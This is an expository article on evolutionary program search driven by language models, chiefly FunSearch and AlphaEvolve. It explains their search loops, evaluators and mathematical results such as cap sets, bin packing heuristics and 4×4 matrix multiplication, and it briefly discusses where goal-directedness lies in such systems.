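# Evolutionary program search with language models: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the question of goal-directedness

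## How a language model can drive an evolutionary search

Evolutionary program search with language models is a way of finding computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A language model writes a new version of a program, code runs and scores it, and the better versions go into the model's next prompt as material to improve on. After thousands or millions of rounds, people use the best program or the mathematical object it produces. The best-known systems are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) places them in the fastest-growing branch of work on optimisation with language models, on which one survey catalogues more than 180 papers.

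### The parts of the loop

The whole cycle is called the *search loop*. The *proposer* is the language model, or an agent built on one, that writes new or changed programs. Each program it writes is a *candidate*. The *evaluator* is ordinary code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Candidates that crash, run out of time or produce something invalid are normally discarded. The rest go into the *program database* with their scores, and a selection rule picks a few programs from the database to include in the next prompt. The program that people keep at the end of the search is the *evolved program*.

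A search that always builds on the highest-scoring program tends to get stuck when every small change lowers the score, even if a very different program would score higher. Databases therefore keep a variety of programs. Some divide the population into *islands*, subpopulations that evolve mostly separately. *MAP-Elites*, an older method from evolutionary computing, keeps the best candidate for each combination of chosen features.

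People provide the loop's starting inputs. An AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem statement in plain language, a first program (typically a naive one) and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). The *problem formulation* is the choice of what a candidate may be, how the evaluator scores it and what the proposer is told. A *fixed objective* is a scoring rule that people set before the search and that the search cannot rewrite. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), a geometer's account of three AlphaEvolve projects, recommends thinking of the evaluation code as "immutable mathematics", because changing the evolving program alters the search strategy, while changing the evaluator alters the meaning of the experiment.

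The objective stays fixed during a run but often changes between runs. Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who started more than 2,300 experiments in three months and kept revising what they asked for as results came in.

### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

The method needs a problem for which code can grade attempts quickly and reliably. Many problems meet this condition even though nobody knows a fast way to find the best answer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues), the paper that introduced FunSearch, gives NP-complete optimisation problems as an example. A computer can measure the quality of a proposed answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method solves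 these problems.

A smaller problem of the same kind is to choose as many whole numbers from 1 to n as possible so that no three are equally spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are. A proposed set is easy to check by testing, for each pair, whether the number halfway between them is also in the set. Finding the largest set is harder because the number of subsets grows quickly with n. There are only 512 for n = 9, but about 3 × 10⁶³ for n = 211, the largest n for which the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the exact maximum size.

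Checking a valid set of five numbers proves that five is possible but does not settle whether six is. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describe it as a tool for finding constructions, not for proving bounds that hold for every possible construction. They also found that it does best when the score is smooth enough to improve in small steps. Bérczi's toy example, packing equal circles into a square, has such a score. The evaluator takes the circles' centres and computes the largest radius that fits, so moving one circle slightly can make the result slightly better or worse. In the spacing puzzle, the score changes only by whole numbers, so a candidate that almost has room for another number scores no higher.

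### A search worked by hand

In an example with n = 9, people write the fixed part of the program, which goes through the numbers in some order and keeps each one that doesn't form an equally spaced triple with any two already kept. The search can change only the order.

The first candidate goes through the numbers in rising order. It keeps 1 and 2, rejects 3, keeps 4 and 5, and then rejects the rest because 6 would complete 2, 4, 6; 7 would complete 1, 4, 7; 8 would complete 2, 5, 8; and 9 would complete 1, 5, 9. The evaluator counts four numbers.

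Suppose the model then proposes to take the odd numbers first. The program keeps 1 and 3, rejects 5, keeps 7 and 9, and finds that every even number lies halfway between two numbers already in the set. That is four again, with a different set. A further proposal works inwards from both ends. It keeps 1, 9, 2 and 8, rejects 3 and 7, has room for 4, and rejects 6 (because of 4, 6, 8) and 5 (because of 1, 5, 9). The evaluator counts five. The database now holds the text of three programs with their scores:

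| Candidate | Order of trial | Set kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Odd numbers first | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 4 |
| Inwards from both ends | 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 | 5 |

A prompt in the manner of FunSearch contains two of the stored programs, the lower-scoring one first, and breaks off after the header of the next version, which the model has to complete:

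```python
def order_v0(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))

def order_v1(n):
    out, low, high = [], 1, n
    while low < high:
        out += [low, high]
        low, high = low + 1, high - 1
    return out + [low] if low == high else out

def order_v2(n):
```

Five is the maximum for n = 9. The OEIS lists this set as an example, and in another OEIS entry, *A262347*, McNew (2015) counts exactly four sets of that size. The loop cannot detect that it has reached the maximum, so it would keep prompting the model until someone stopped it or the budget ran out.

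Whether the mutation counts as an improvement also depends on the choice of n = 9. On the numbers from 1 to 20, the rising order and the inward order both give eight numbers, one short of the best possible nine, so the same mutation would not have improved the score.

### Why search over programs

Evolving a program can be useful even when the answer is only a list of five numbers. Georgiev and colleagues compare the method with ordinary local search, which would start from a random object, such as a network of 50 points, and add or remove one link at a time for as long as the score improves. Calling a language model takes vastly more computation than changing a link, so a search over programs has to work with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. They argue that this smaller number is often enough, because many of the best mathematical objects have short, elegant descriptions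 as code, and several natural programs may produce the same object. The countless messy objects on which local search gets stuck may correspond to no simple program, in which case the program search never visits them.

A program also carries over to other cases. The function for the inward order runs unchanged for any n, and a mathematician can read it and ask why it works.

Some problems have best answers with no simple description, so for these Georgiev and colleagues evolve programs that themselves search for an answer. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and is given that object's score. One slow call to the model thus produces a program that searches through millions of objects with little compute. But people can no longer easily tell from the program why the answer looks as it does.

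### From random mutation to language models

Researchers were evolving programs long before they used language models to do it. *Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012) traces the idea from Alan Turing, who wrote about evolutionary search in 1948, through Lawrence Fogel's evolved finite-state machines of the 1960s, to John Koza, whose 1992 book gave genetic programming its standard form. In that form, which Koza and Poli set out step by step in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, a program is a tree of operations. People list the permitted ingredients beforehand, such as a variable, some constants and the four operations of arithmetic. The computer generates a random first population, scores every program and picks parents with a probability that depends on their scores. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a randomly grown one, and crossover swaps branches between two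 parents. These hand-written operators guarantee that the offspring will run, but they make changes at random, without using any information about which ones make sense. Small random changes to code often alter its behaviour drastically, and they almost never produce a repair that needs several coordinated edits.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, replaced random mutation with a language model trained on the edits that programmers record on GitHub. In one test, they planted up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, then tried to repair it with a single mutation. With all five bugs present, none of 100,000 random mutations succeeded, while the model could fix them all in one step. The bugs were four misnamed variables and one wrong number, common mistakes that suited a model trained on programmers'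 corrections. In a harder test, they put the model into a MAP-Elites loop that designed two-dimensional walking robots, a domain absent from its training data. The database was a grid of 1,728 cells, sorted by the robots' height, width and mass. At each step, the model changed a program from an occupied cell, and the loop kept the result if the new robot's cell was empty or held a robot that covered less ground. Each run began with one mediocre hand-written program and went through about a million evaluations, and most runs filled nearly the whole grid.

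### How the loop differs from training and from long reasoning

Scores also guide reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In the basic search loop, by contrast, the proposer is a *frozen model*, whose weights stay the same throughout the search. A language model "remembers nothing between prompts", as *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) puts it, so the loop has to store any results that later rounds need. In the paper's sample mutation, the prompt asks for a new version of the formula (x0 * x1) + (1 - 0), and the model replies with (x0 * x1) + 1. The two formulas always give the same value, so the evaluator can't give the new one a better score than its parent. Yet a frozen model is exactly as likely to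 make the same edit the next time it receives the same prompt.

Bérczi loosely likens AlphaEvolve to reinforcement learning, with programs as states, the model's edits as actions and the score as the value of a state. The comparison fits in that scores influence which programs come next, but it fails in that rewards don't change the model. The search's gains are stored as text in the database, so if someone empties the database, the next search starts from scratch. Lehman and colleagues treated training as a separate, additional step. They ran their loop with an unchanged model, then trained the model on edits the loop had accepted, which improved later runs considerably.

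A model can also work through a problem in one long chain of reasoning. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was a general-purpose reasoning model with no scaffolding for searching through proof strategies, and outside mathematicians checked the finished proof. Such a model has to keep its argument coherent from beginning to end. In a search loop, each call only has to contribute one change, and a score from outside the model determines whether later calls build on it.

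### Where a goal could be

Koza and Poli remark that the fitness measure "implicitly specifies the search's desired goal". Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention a language model "whose goal is to provide creative solutions". Bäuerle and colleagues attribute the goal to the user, who expresses it in the problem statement, the first program and the evaluator. None of these passing remarks amounts to a theory, but each places the goal somewhere different. If people set the objective and a machine checks it, what in the system, if anything, has a goal?

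One can ask this of the model, the loop and the evolved program, and the spacing puzzle suggests that the answers may differ. The model completes a text that breaks off after a function header, and it would complete a different text just as readily. The loop moves towards larger sets, although each of its parts performs only a narrow step. The evolved program is a rule for listing numbers in a certain order, and it does not measure the size of a set. A program evolved to search for 100 seconds, by contrast, would spend that time comparing one object with another and keeping the better one.

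## FunSearch: evolving a single function

FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", combined a language model with evolutionary search to set new records on open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in December 2023. People wrote nearly all of the program and left one short function for the model to rewrite. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, and the researchers did not train it further. Codey is weak by the standards of 2026, and later systems have removed several of FunSearch's restrictions. But the design is simple, and the paper's supplement gives its settings and pseudocode, so readers can follow a whole run step by step.

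### The cap set problem

FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem, which is related to the spacing puzzle in the previous section. The problem concerns vectors, which here are lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, where n is called the dimension. Addition wraps round, so 2 + 1 = 0. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three different ones add up to zero in every position. In this arithmetic, three different vectors add up to zero exactly when they are equally spaced, which also means they lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension.

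In dimension 2, the largest cap set contains four of the nine vectors. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112 out of 729. Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate about 3^1600 possibilities, far too many to try one by one. They add that mathematicians do not agree on what the right answer should look like.

### A skeleton with one gap

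The human-written part of the program is called the *skeleton*. For cap sets, it lists all the vectors and calls a function named `priority`, which gives each vector a number. It then goes through the vectors from the highest number to the lowest and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The evaluator returns the size of the finished set. In condensed form:

```python
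def solve(n):
    cap = []
    for v in sorted(all_vectors(n), key=lambda v: -priority(v, n)):
        if can_be_added(v, cap):
            cap.append(v)
    return cap

def priority(v, n):   # the only part the search can change
    return 0.0
```

This procedure is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best-ranked vector that still fits and never undoes a choice. It always produces a valid cap set, whatever numbers `priority` returns, so a poor function that runs properly produces a small one.

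The starting function gives every vector the same priority, and the skeleton then takes them in dictionary order. In dimension 3 it keeps 000 and 001, rejects 002 (the three add up to zero), keeps 010 and 011, and for the same reason rejects every other vector that contains a 2. It ends with the eight vectors made only of 0s and 1s. In dimension n, the starting function likewise gives 2ⁿ vectors, or 256 in dimension 8.

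A better function changes the order. This one, written here as an illustration, puts a vector first if its last entry equals the sum of the squares of the other two:

```python
def priority(v, n):
    return 1.0 if v[2] == (v[0]**2 + v[1]**2) % 3 else 0.0
```

Nine vectors pass the test: 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. No three of them add up to zero, so the skeleton accepts all nine before it processes any others. Nine is the maximum in dimension 3. The function does not refer to lines or triples, or check which vectors are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such functions work so well. They also tried functions that could use the current set in more sophisticated ways, but got no better results.

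### One round of the search

Each round began with a prompt in the form shown earlier for the spacing puzzle. For cap sets, the prompt started with a line describing the program ("Finds large cap sets") and the import lines, followed by the two stored functions. It left out the rest of the skeleton. Comments described `priority_v1` as an improved version of `priority_v0`, and `priority_v2`, which the model had yet to write, as an improved version of `priority_v1`. Two example functions gave better results than one, and adding more helped little.

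Fifteen processes each requested four completions per prompt from the model, and 140 evaluators ran the completed functions on ordinary processors. The processes worked asynchronously, so a slow evaluation didn't hold up the others.

Each function ran in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that kept it off the internet and stopped it if it exceeded its time or memory limit, which for cap sets were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes. The evaluator also rejected functions that called an earlier version. It could test a function on several inputs, such as several dimensions, and according to the pseudocode the function entered the database if at least one input produced a valid score.

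### Choosing the next examples

The program database had ten islands, each starting with a copy of the initial program. For each prompt, the system picked an island at random, took both examples from it and stored the resulting functions there. Every four hours, it ranked the islands by their best program, emptied the lower five and restarted each with the best program from a randomly chosen one of the other five. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to small experiments running in parallel. The reset ends those that have got stuck and gives the promising ones more time.

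Within an island, programs with identical scores on every test input formed a group. The system first drew groups and then one program from each, so a large family of programs with the same results didn't gain extra weight through its numbers. The probability of drawing group i was

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{m \bmod N}{N}\right)$$

Here sᵢ is the group's score, for example its average over the test inputs, and m is the number of programs on the island. T is the *temperature*, and the lower it is, the more the choice favours the highest-scoring groups. With T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000, the temperature fell from 0.1 towards zero as programs accumulated and returned to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs.

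How strongly this favours the best group depends on the scale of the scores. In the spacing puzzle, the three stored programs would form two groups, scoring 4 and 5. At a temperature of 0.1, a lead of one point multiplies a group's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a draw would almost always pick the higher-scoring group. The same is true of cap sets in a single dimension, so much of the variety there has to come from the islands. In bin packing, described below, the score can be an average over 20 test cases. Saving one bin in one case raises that score by only 0.05 and the weight by a factor of about 1.6, so weaker groups have a real chance of being drawn at the start of each cycle.

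Within a group, where all programs had the same score, the system was more likely to draw shorter ones. The printed formula for this step has a sign error that would make it favour longer programs, but the intention is clear from the text. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say this bias towards short code lets the system handle much larger structured problems than traditional searches can.

### The set of 512 vectors

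FunSearch matched the known records in dimensions 3 to 7 and beat the record in dimension 8:

| Dimension | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
| Starting function | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Record before FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

Mathematicians had reached 496 with a complicated combination of cap sets from lower dimensions. Nothing in the skeleton told FunSearch about such combinations.

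The result was hard to reproduce, as only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the paper's results took on the order of a million model samples, but they give no separate figure for the cap set runs. They estimate that a related search, which took about two million samples, cost $800 to $1,400 on Google's cloud using the open model StarCoder.

The winning function is about thirty lines of arithmetic with no evident plan. If a vector contains no zeros, the function adds 64 to its score, then multiplies the score by 1.5 for each of three pairs of mirrored positions whose entries match. Otherwise, the score depends on how many zeros there are and where they are. The researchers noticed that the first 128 vectors in the resulting set had no zeros, a pattern they could see because the program had put the vectors in order. They then looked in the code for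 the rule behind it and found the mirrored pairs. After further analysis, they rewrote the set as four blocks of 128 vectors, each block with its own defining property. The construction resembled the Hill cap, the largest possible set in dimension 6, with 112 vectors, but they left open whether it would generalise.

Three years later, Holden's *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026) explained the resemblance with a general construction that replaces two coordinates of a suitable cap set with four. Applied to the Hill cap, the construction gives a 512-vector set in dimension 8 that is the FunSearch set in different coordinates. It also turns a 236-vector cap from 1994 into a cap of 1,104 vectors in dimension 9. This cap has three layers of 512, 80 and 512 vectors, and both outer layers are equivalent to the FunSearch set. The previous record in dimension 9 was 1,082,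 which FunSearch had equalled with a different priority function. Holden still lists 512 as the best known size in dimension 8.

### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. Its size grows roughly as Cⁿ for some constant C, and a large cap set in any one dimension gives a lower bound on C. The set of 512 gives a bound of only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which was below the existing bound of 2.2180. FunSearch therefore searched for *admissible sets*, collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. The skeleton was again greedy, and the search evolved its priority function.

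The first success raised the bound to 2.2184. To understand the function behind it, Romera-Paredes and colleagues continued the search with a different score, which subtracted a millionth of a point for every vector outside the set that had a higher priority than some member of it. They expected functions to be easier to read if the skeleton had to correct them less. The new function was longer, but its code clearly treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers checked that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged.

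The researchers then wrote a new skeleton that could build only sets with this symmetry. The restriction made the search space much smaller, so FunSearch could work in higher dimensions. It found an admissible set of 237,984 vectors that raised the lower bound to 2.2202, still far from the proven upper limit of about 2.756. All 15 runs on three admissible-set problems improved on the bound of 2.2180, a much higher success rate than that of the direct search in dimension 8.

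The model proposed the function that contained the symmetry, but people recognised the symmetry and changed the problem formulation twice, first the score and then the skeleton. FunSearch could not make either change during a run.

*X-evolve* (2025), another method that combines a language model with evolutionary search, later raised the lower bound to 2.2203. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, used a new way of combining sets across dimensions to prove that the constant is greater than 2.2292, a larger improvement than FunSearch's.

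### Packing items as they arrive

The second main test was *online bin packing*. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule assigns each one to a bin of fixed capacity as it arrives, without information about later items. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The baselines were two standard rules. *First fit* uses the first bin with enough room, and *best fit* uses the fullest bin with enough room.

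The evolving function received the size of the new item and the remaining space in each bin that could hold it, and returned a score for each bin. The skeleton then placed the item in the bin with the highest score. The search started from the best-fit heuristic, and each candidate function's own score was the negative of the number of bins it used.

For a benchmark known as the OR-Library, Romera-Paredes and colleagues generated 20 training cases of 120 items each, with sizes between 20 and 100 and bins of capacity 150. They picked the best function on 20 separate cases of 250 items and then tested it on the benchmark's own data. A second set of experiments drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, which a rule that cannot see future items usually has no way of reaching:

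| Test data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (250 items) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

This was a much easier target than the cap set record. All ten runs on the Weibull data beat both baselines and averaged 0.44% on the 10,000-item tests. An independent reimplementation in *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same 5.30% on OR1.

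Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the evolved rule for the OR-Library does. If the item would leave a gap of at most 7 in some bin, the rule puts it there, favouring the tightest fit. Otherwise it takes the first bin that would keep more than 21 units free, opening a new one if necessary, so it never leaves a gap of more than 7 and at most 21.

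Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one open bin has 75 units free and another has 90. Best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 15, which will stay empty because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule chooses the second and leaves 30, enough for one more small item. So the rule either fills a bin almost completely or leaves room for another item. This helps only if enough items are still to come. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit does better on average with fewer than 90 items, while with 500 items the evolved rule uses about 2% fewer bins.

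They dispute the claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. The OR-Library rule is a list of if-statements, several of which have no practical effect. The Weibull rule is harder to understand because its last step subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. They needed several sets of experiments to find out how it behaves. They then used their analysis to derive a simple two-parameter rule that performs better and works on a wider range of cases. They also point out that researchers had not studied these particular distributions before, so beating general-purpose rules on them is weak evidence that the problem was hard.

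The evolved rules also generalise poorly to other distributions. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five rules evolved with language models and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 cases from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall and FunSearch's OR-Library rule second, but the Weibull rule used the most excess bins on every dataset. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that their rule generalises, meaning to larger numbers of items from the same distribution, and the OR results support that. But the evaluator scored candidates only on that distribution, so the search did not select for rules that work on others.

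### What the model had to work with

The prompt gave the language model very little information about the search it was part of. It named the task and contained two functions, but left out the routine that builds the cap set, the evaluator's code and the functions' scores. Version numbers and comments indicated that one function was supposed to be better than the other, but not how much better it was or how far either was from the record.

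The model had no tools, so it couldn't run a function before submitting it. If the function crashed, the system sent no error message back. The model retained nothing from earlier calls and could not choose which programs appeared in the next prompt. It also had no information about what the evaluator would do with its answer, or whether the call was the first of the run or the millionth.

Under these conditions, the model could not knowingly carry out a plan across several calls. In each call, it completed a short piece of code, with a hint that the result should be an improvement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of the problem's context, and describe it as a source of "diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". Most of its useful suggestions were only slightly better than the programs in the prompt. The database and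 the evaluator turned them into progress over many rounds, but the search did much worse when random edits replaced the model, as a later section explains.

### Which limits later work lifted

According to the FunSearch paper, the method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton with one separate part to evolve. AlphaEvolve later dropped the third condition by evolving whole programs. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve can also write in any programming language, whereas FunSearch concentrated on Python. Some newer search loops also have proposers that learn during the search or act over many steps. The first two conditions have lasted longer, because this kind of loop still needs scores to select by.

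FunSearch soon no longer needed a specialised code model. In a December 2024 update to their announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) reported that the general-purpose Gemini 1.5 Flash was now good enough. They had used it for programming contests where competitors look for the best approximate solution to a very hard problem. Human programmers wrote the basic structure of each solution and FunSearch evolved the function that guided it. The results could beat those of top-percentile competitors.

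Mathematicians still use the original design because it is cheap and easy to set up. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes using an open version of FunSearch to search for pairs of permutations. The search showed that a known lower bound could be improved. The experiments cost about $10 in calls to a Mistral model, and larger models brought no visible improvement. However, the evolved programs tended not to work well on cases not used in the search.

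## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It runs the same kind of search loop, but the language model can rewrite any part of a program that people allow it to change. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025, with results that ranged from pure mathematics to software already running in Google's data centres. In the accompanying white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) divide the work between people, who define "what", and the system, which figures out "how".

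### One pass through the loop

In condensed form, the loop looks like this:

```python
while budget_left():
    parent, others = database.sample()
    prompt = build_prompt(parent, others)
    edit = model.write(prompt)
    child = apply_edit(edit, parent)
    scores = evaluate(child)
    database.add(child, scores)
```

Before the first pass, a user marks the code that may change by putting one comment line before it and another after it. Everything outside the markers stays as it is. For the spacing puzzle from the first section, the file might contain:

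```python
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def order(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate():
    kept = greedy_set(order(9))   # fixed rule, outside the markers
    return {"size": len(kept)}
```

The marked code has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. A file can have several marked blocks, so one search can change a function, the code that calls it and the settings of both. The `evaluate` function returns one or more named scores, and higher scores are better.

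Each pass draws from the database a parent program for the model to change and several others as inspiration. Novikov and colleagues describe the database only briefly, as a combination of ideas from MAP-Elites and islands.

The prompt contains these programs with their scores and usually their output. In the white paper's example, which evolves an image classifier, an earlier program has an accuracy of 79.6% and the current one 86.2%, and the model has to propose a change to the latter. Users can add instructions, equations or whole research papers. They can also supply alternative wordings, and the system picks among them at random to get more varied replies.

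AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its prompts. In an extra step, the model suggests instructions and context for future prompts. AlphaEvolve stores these suggestions in a second database and evolves them alongside the programs. With this option on, the search rewrites part of the problem formulation during the run, while the scoring rule stays fixed.

The model normally replies with a set of edits. Each one quotes the lines to find and gives the lines to put in their place. In the spacing puzzle, this edit would produce the order that takes the odd numbers first:

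```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
=======
    return list(range(1, n + 1, 2)) + list(range(2, n + 1, 2))
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

One reply can contain several such edits in different places, and the prompt includes an instruction to keep them consistent. For very short programs, users can have the model output the full code instead.

AlphaEvolve uses two language models to write code. In the white paper's experiments, these were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash is faster and generates many ideas, while Pro occasionally generates a better one.

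AlphaEvolve can evaluate candidates in stages. Each candidate first runs on small, easy tests, and only those that do well enough go on to harder tests that need more computation. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, and either add the grade to the scores or discard candidates that fail. But Novikov and colleagues have not optimised the system for such judgements, and their results are based on scores from running code.

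AlphaEvolve can score a program on several metrics. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results even when people care about only one metric. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to have different structures, so the prompts contain more varied examples.

### What changed from FunSearch

The white paper compares the typical behaviour of the two systems:

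| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluating one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, with a clear benefit |
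| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, output, instructions, literature |
| Scores | One | One or several |

Several of these differences depend on each other. Because stronger models make better suggestions, the search needs fewer of them and can handle problems with slow evaluations, such as training a small neural network to see how well it learns. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. At that rate, a thousand candidates take 100,000 hours, while a million would take 100 million.

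Unlike FunSearch's model, AlphaEvolve's usually receives a full statement of the problem and the scores of earlier attempts, so it can reason within a single call about what would raise the score. The model is still frozen, though Novikov and colleagues mention training future models on the search's results as a natural next step.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

A candidate can be a search heuristic, a program that spends a fixed time looking for the best object it can find. Georgiev and colleagues call this approach *search mode* and used it whenever they wanted a good object and did not need to understand the program that found it. The heuristic receives the best object found so far and has to improve it.

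This changes which programs do well as the run goes on. Early on, a heuristic that makes large, rough changes gains the most. Once the object is already good, tiny adjustments work better. The record often comes from a chain of specialised programs, each starting from the object the previous one produced. The last program in the chain might do badly if it started from a random object.

In *generalizer mode*, a candidate has to solve the problem for any size n, and its score combines its results over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalised better when the prompt contained good solutions only for small n. They suggest that having less data encourages more fundamental ideas.

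One of their successes concerns *Kakeya sets*, which contain a complete line in every direction. The question is how small such a set can be. They worked in a finite space whose points are triples (x, y, z) of whole numbers modulo a prime p, so arithmetic wraps round as it did for cap sets. AlphaEvolve scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the size of the space, over many large primes. For every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, one program gave a set of size

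$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8},$$

which is 53 of the 125 points when p = 5. Most of the set consists of points for which y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z are both squares modulo p, where g = (p − 1)/4. In almost every direction, one can choose a line along which both expressions are perfect squares, so the whole line belongs to the set. Some extra points with x = 0 supply the remaining directions.

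The improvement was small, since mathematicians already knew the first two terms of the formula. The program gave a rule for infinitely many primes, but scores on a finite list of primes cannot prove such a rule. Georgiev and colleagues passed it to Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, which derived the formula and a proof. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then turned the proof into one that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

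For the related problem of *Nikodym sets*, AlphaEvolve produced a promising construction from complicated surfaces. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument, which improved on both AlphaEvolve's construction and the previous record.

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The best-known result in the white paper is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). Each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products, so the standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

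The count leaves out additions because people apply these methods recursively to large matrices. The "entries" are then large blocks, and multiplying two blocks takes far more computation than adding them.

Methods of this kind all have the same form. Number the 16 entries of each matrix, and let r be the number of multiplications. Each multiplication takes a weighted sum of entries of A times a weighted sum of entries of B, and each entry of the result C is a weighted sum of these products:

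$$m_s = \Big(\sum_a u_{sa}A_a\Big)\Big(\sum_b v_{sb}B_b\Big), \qquad C_c = \sum_{s=1}^{r} w_{sc}\,m_s$$

The method is correct for all matrices exactly when the weights satisfy

$$\sum_{s=1}^{r} u_{sa}\,v_{sb}\,w_{sc} = T_{abc}$$

for every combination of a, b and c. Here T is 1 if the product of entry a of A and entry b of B belongs in entry c of C, and 0 otherwise. That makes 4,096 equations, and for r = 48 there are 2,304 unknown weights. Mathematicians call a solution a *tensor decomposition* of rank r.

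AlphaEvolve evolved the program that finds the weights, rather than the weights themselves. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that starts with random weights, measures the error in the equations and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. Over 15 successive mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the rule for adjusting the weights and the way of choosing the starting values, added random noise that fades during the run, and made the program occasionally replace some weights with random numbers. It also added penalties for large weights and for weights far from whole or half numbers.

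The evaluator scored each candidate by running it from many random starting points on a set of matrix sizes. For each size, it recorded the lowest r the candidate reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction matters because r is a whole number and rarely improves. If a program reaches 49 from more starting points than its parent did, it is better, but r alone would not show the improvement.

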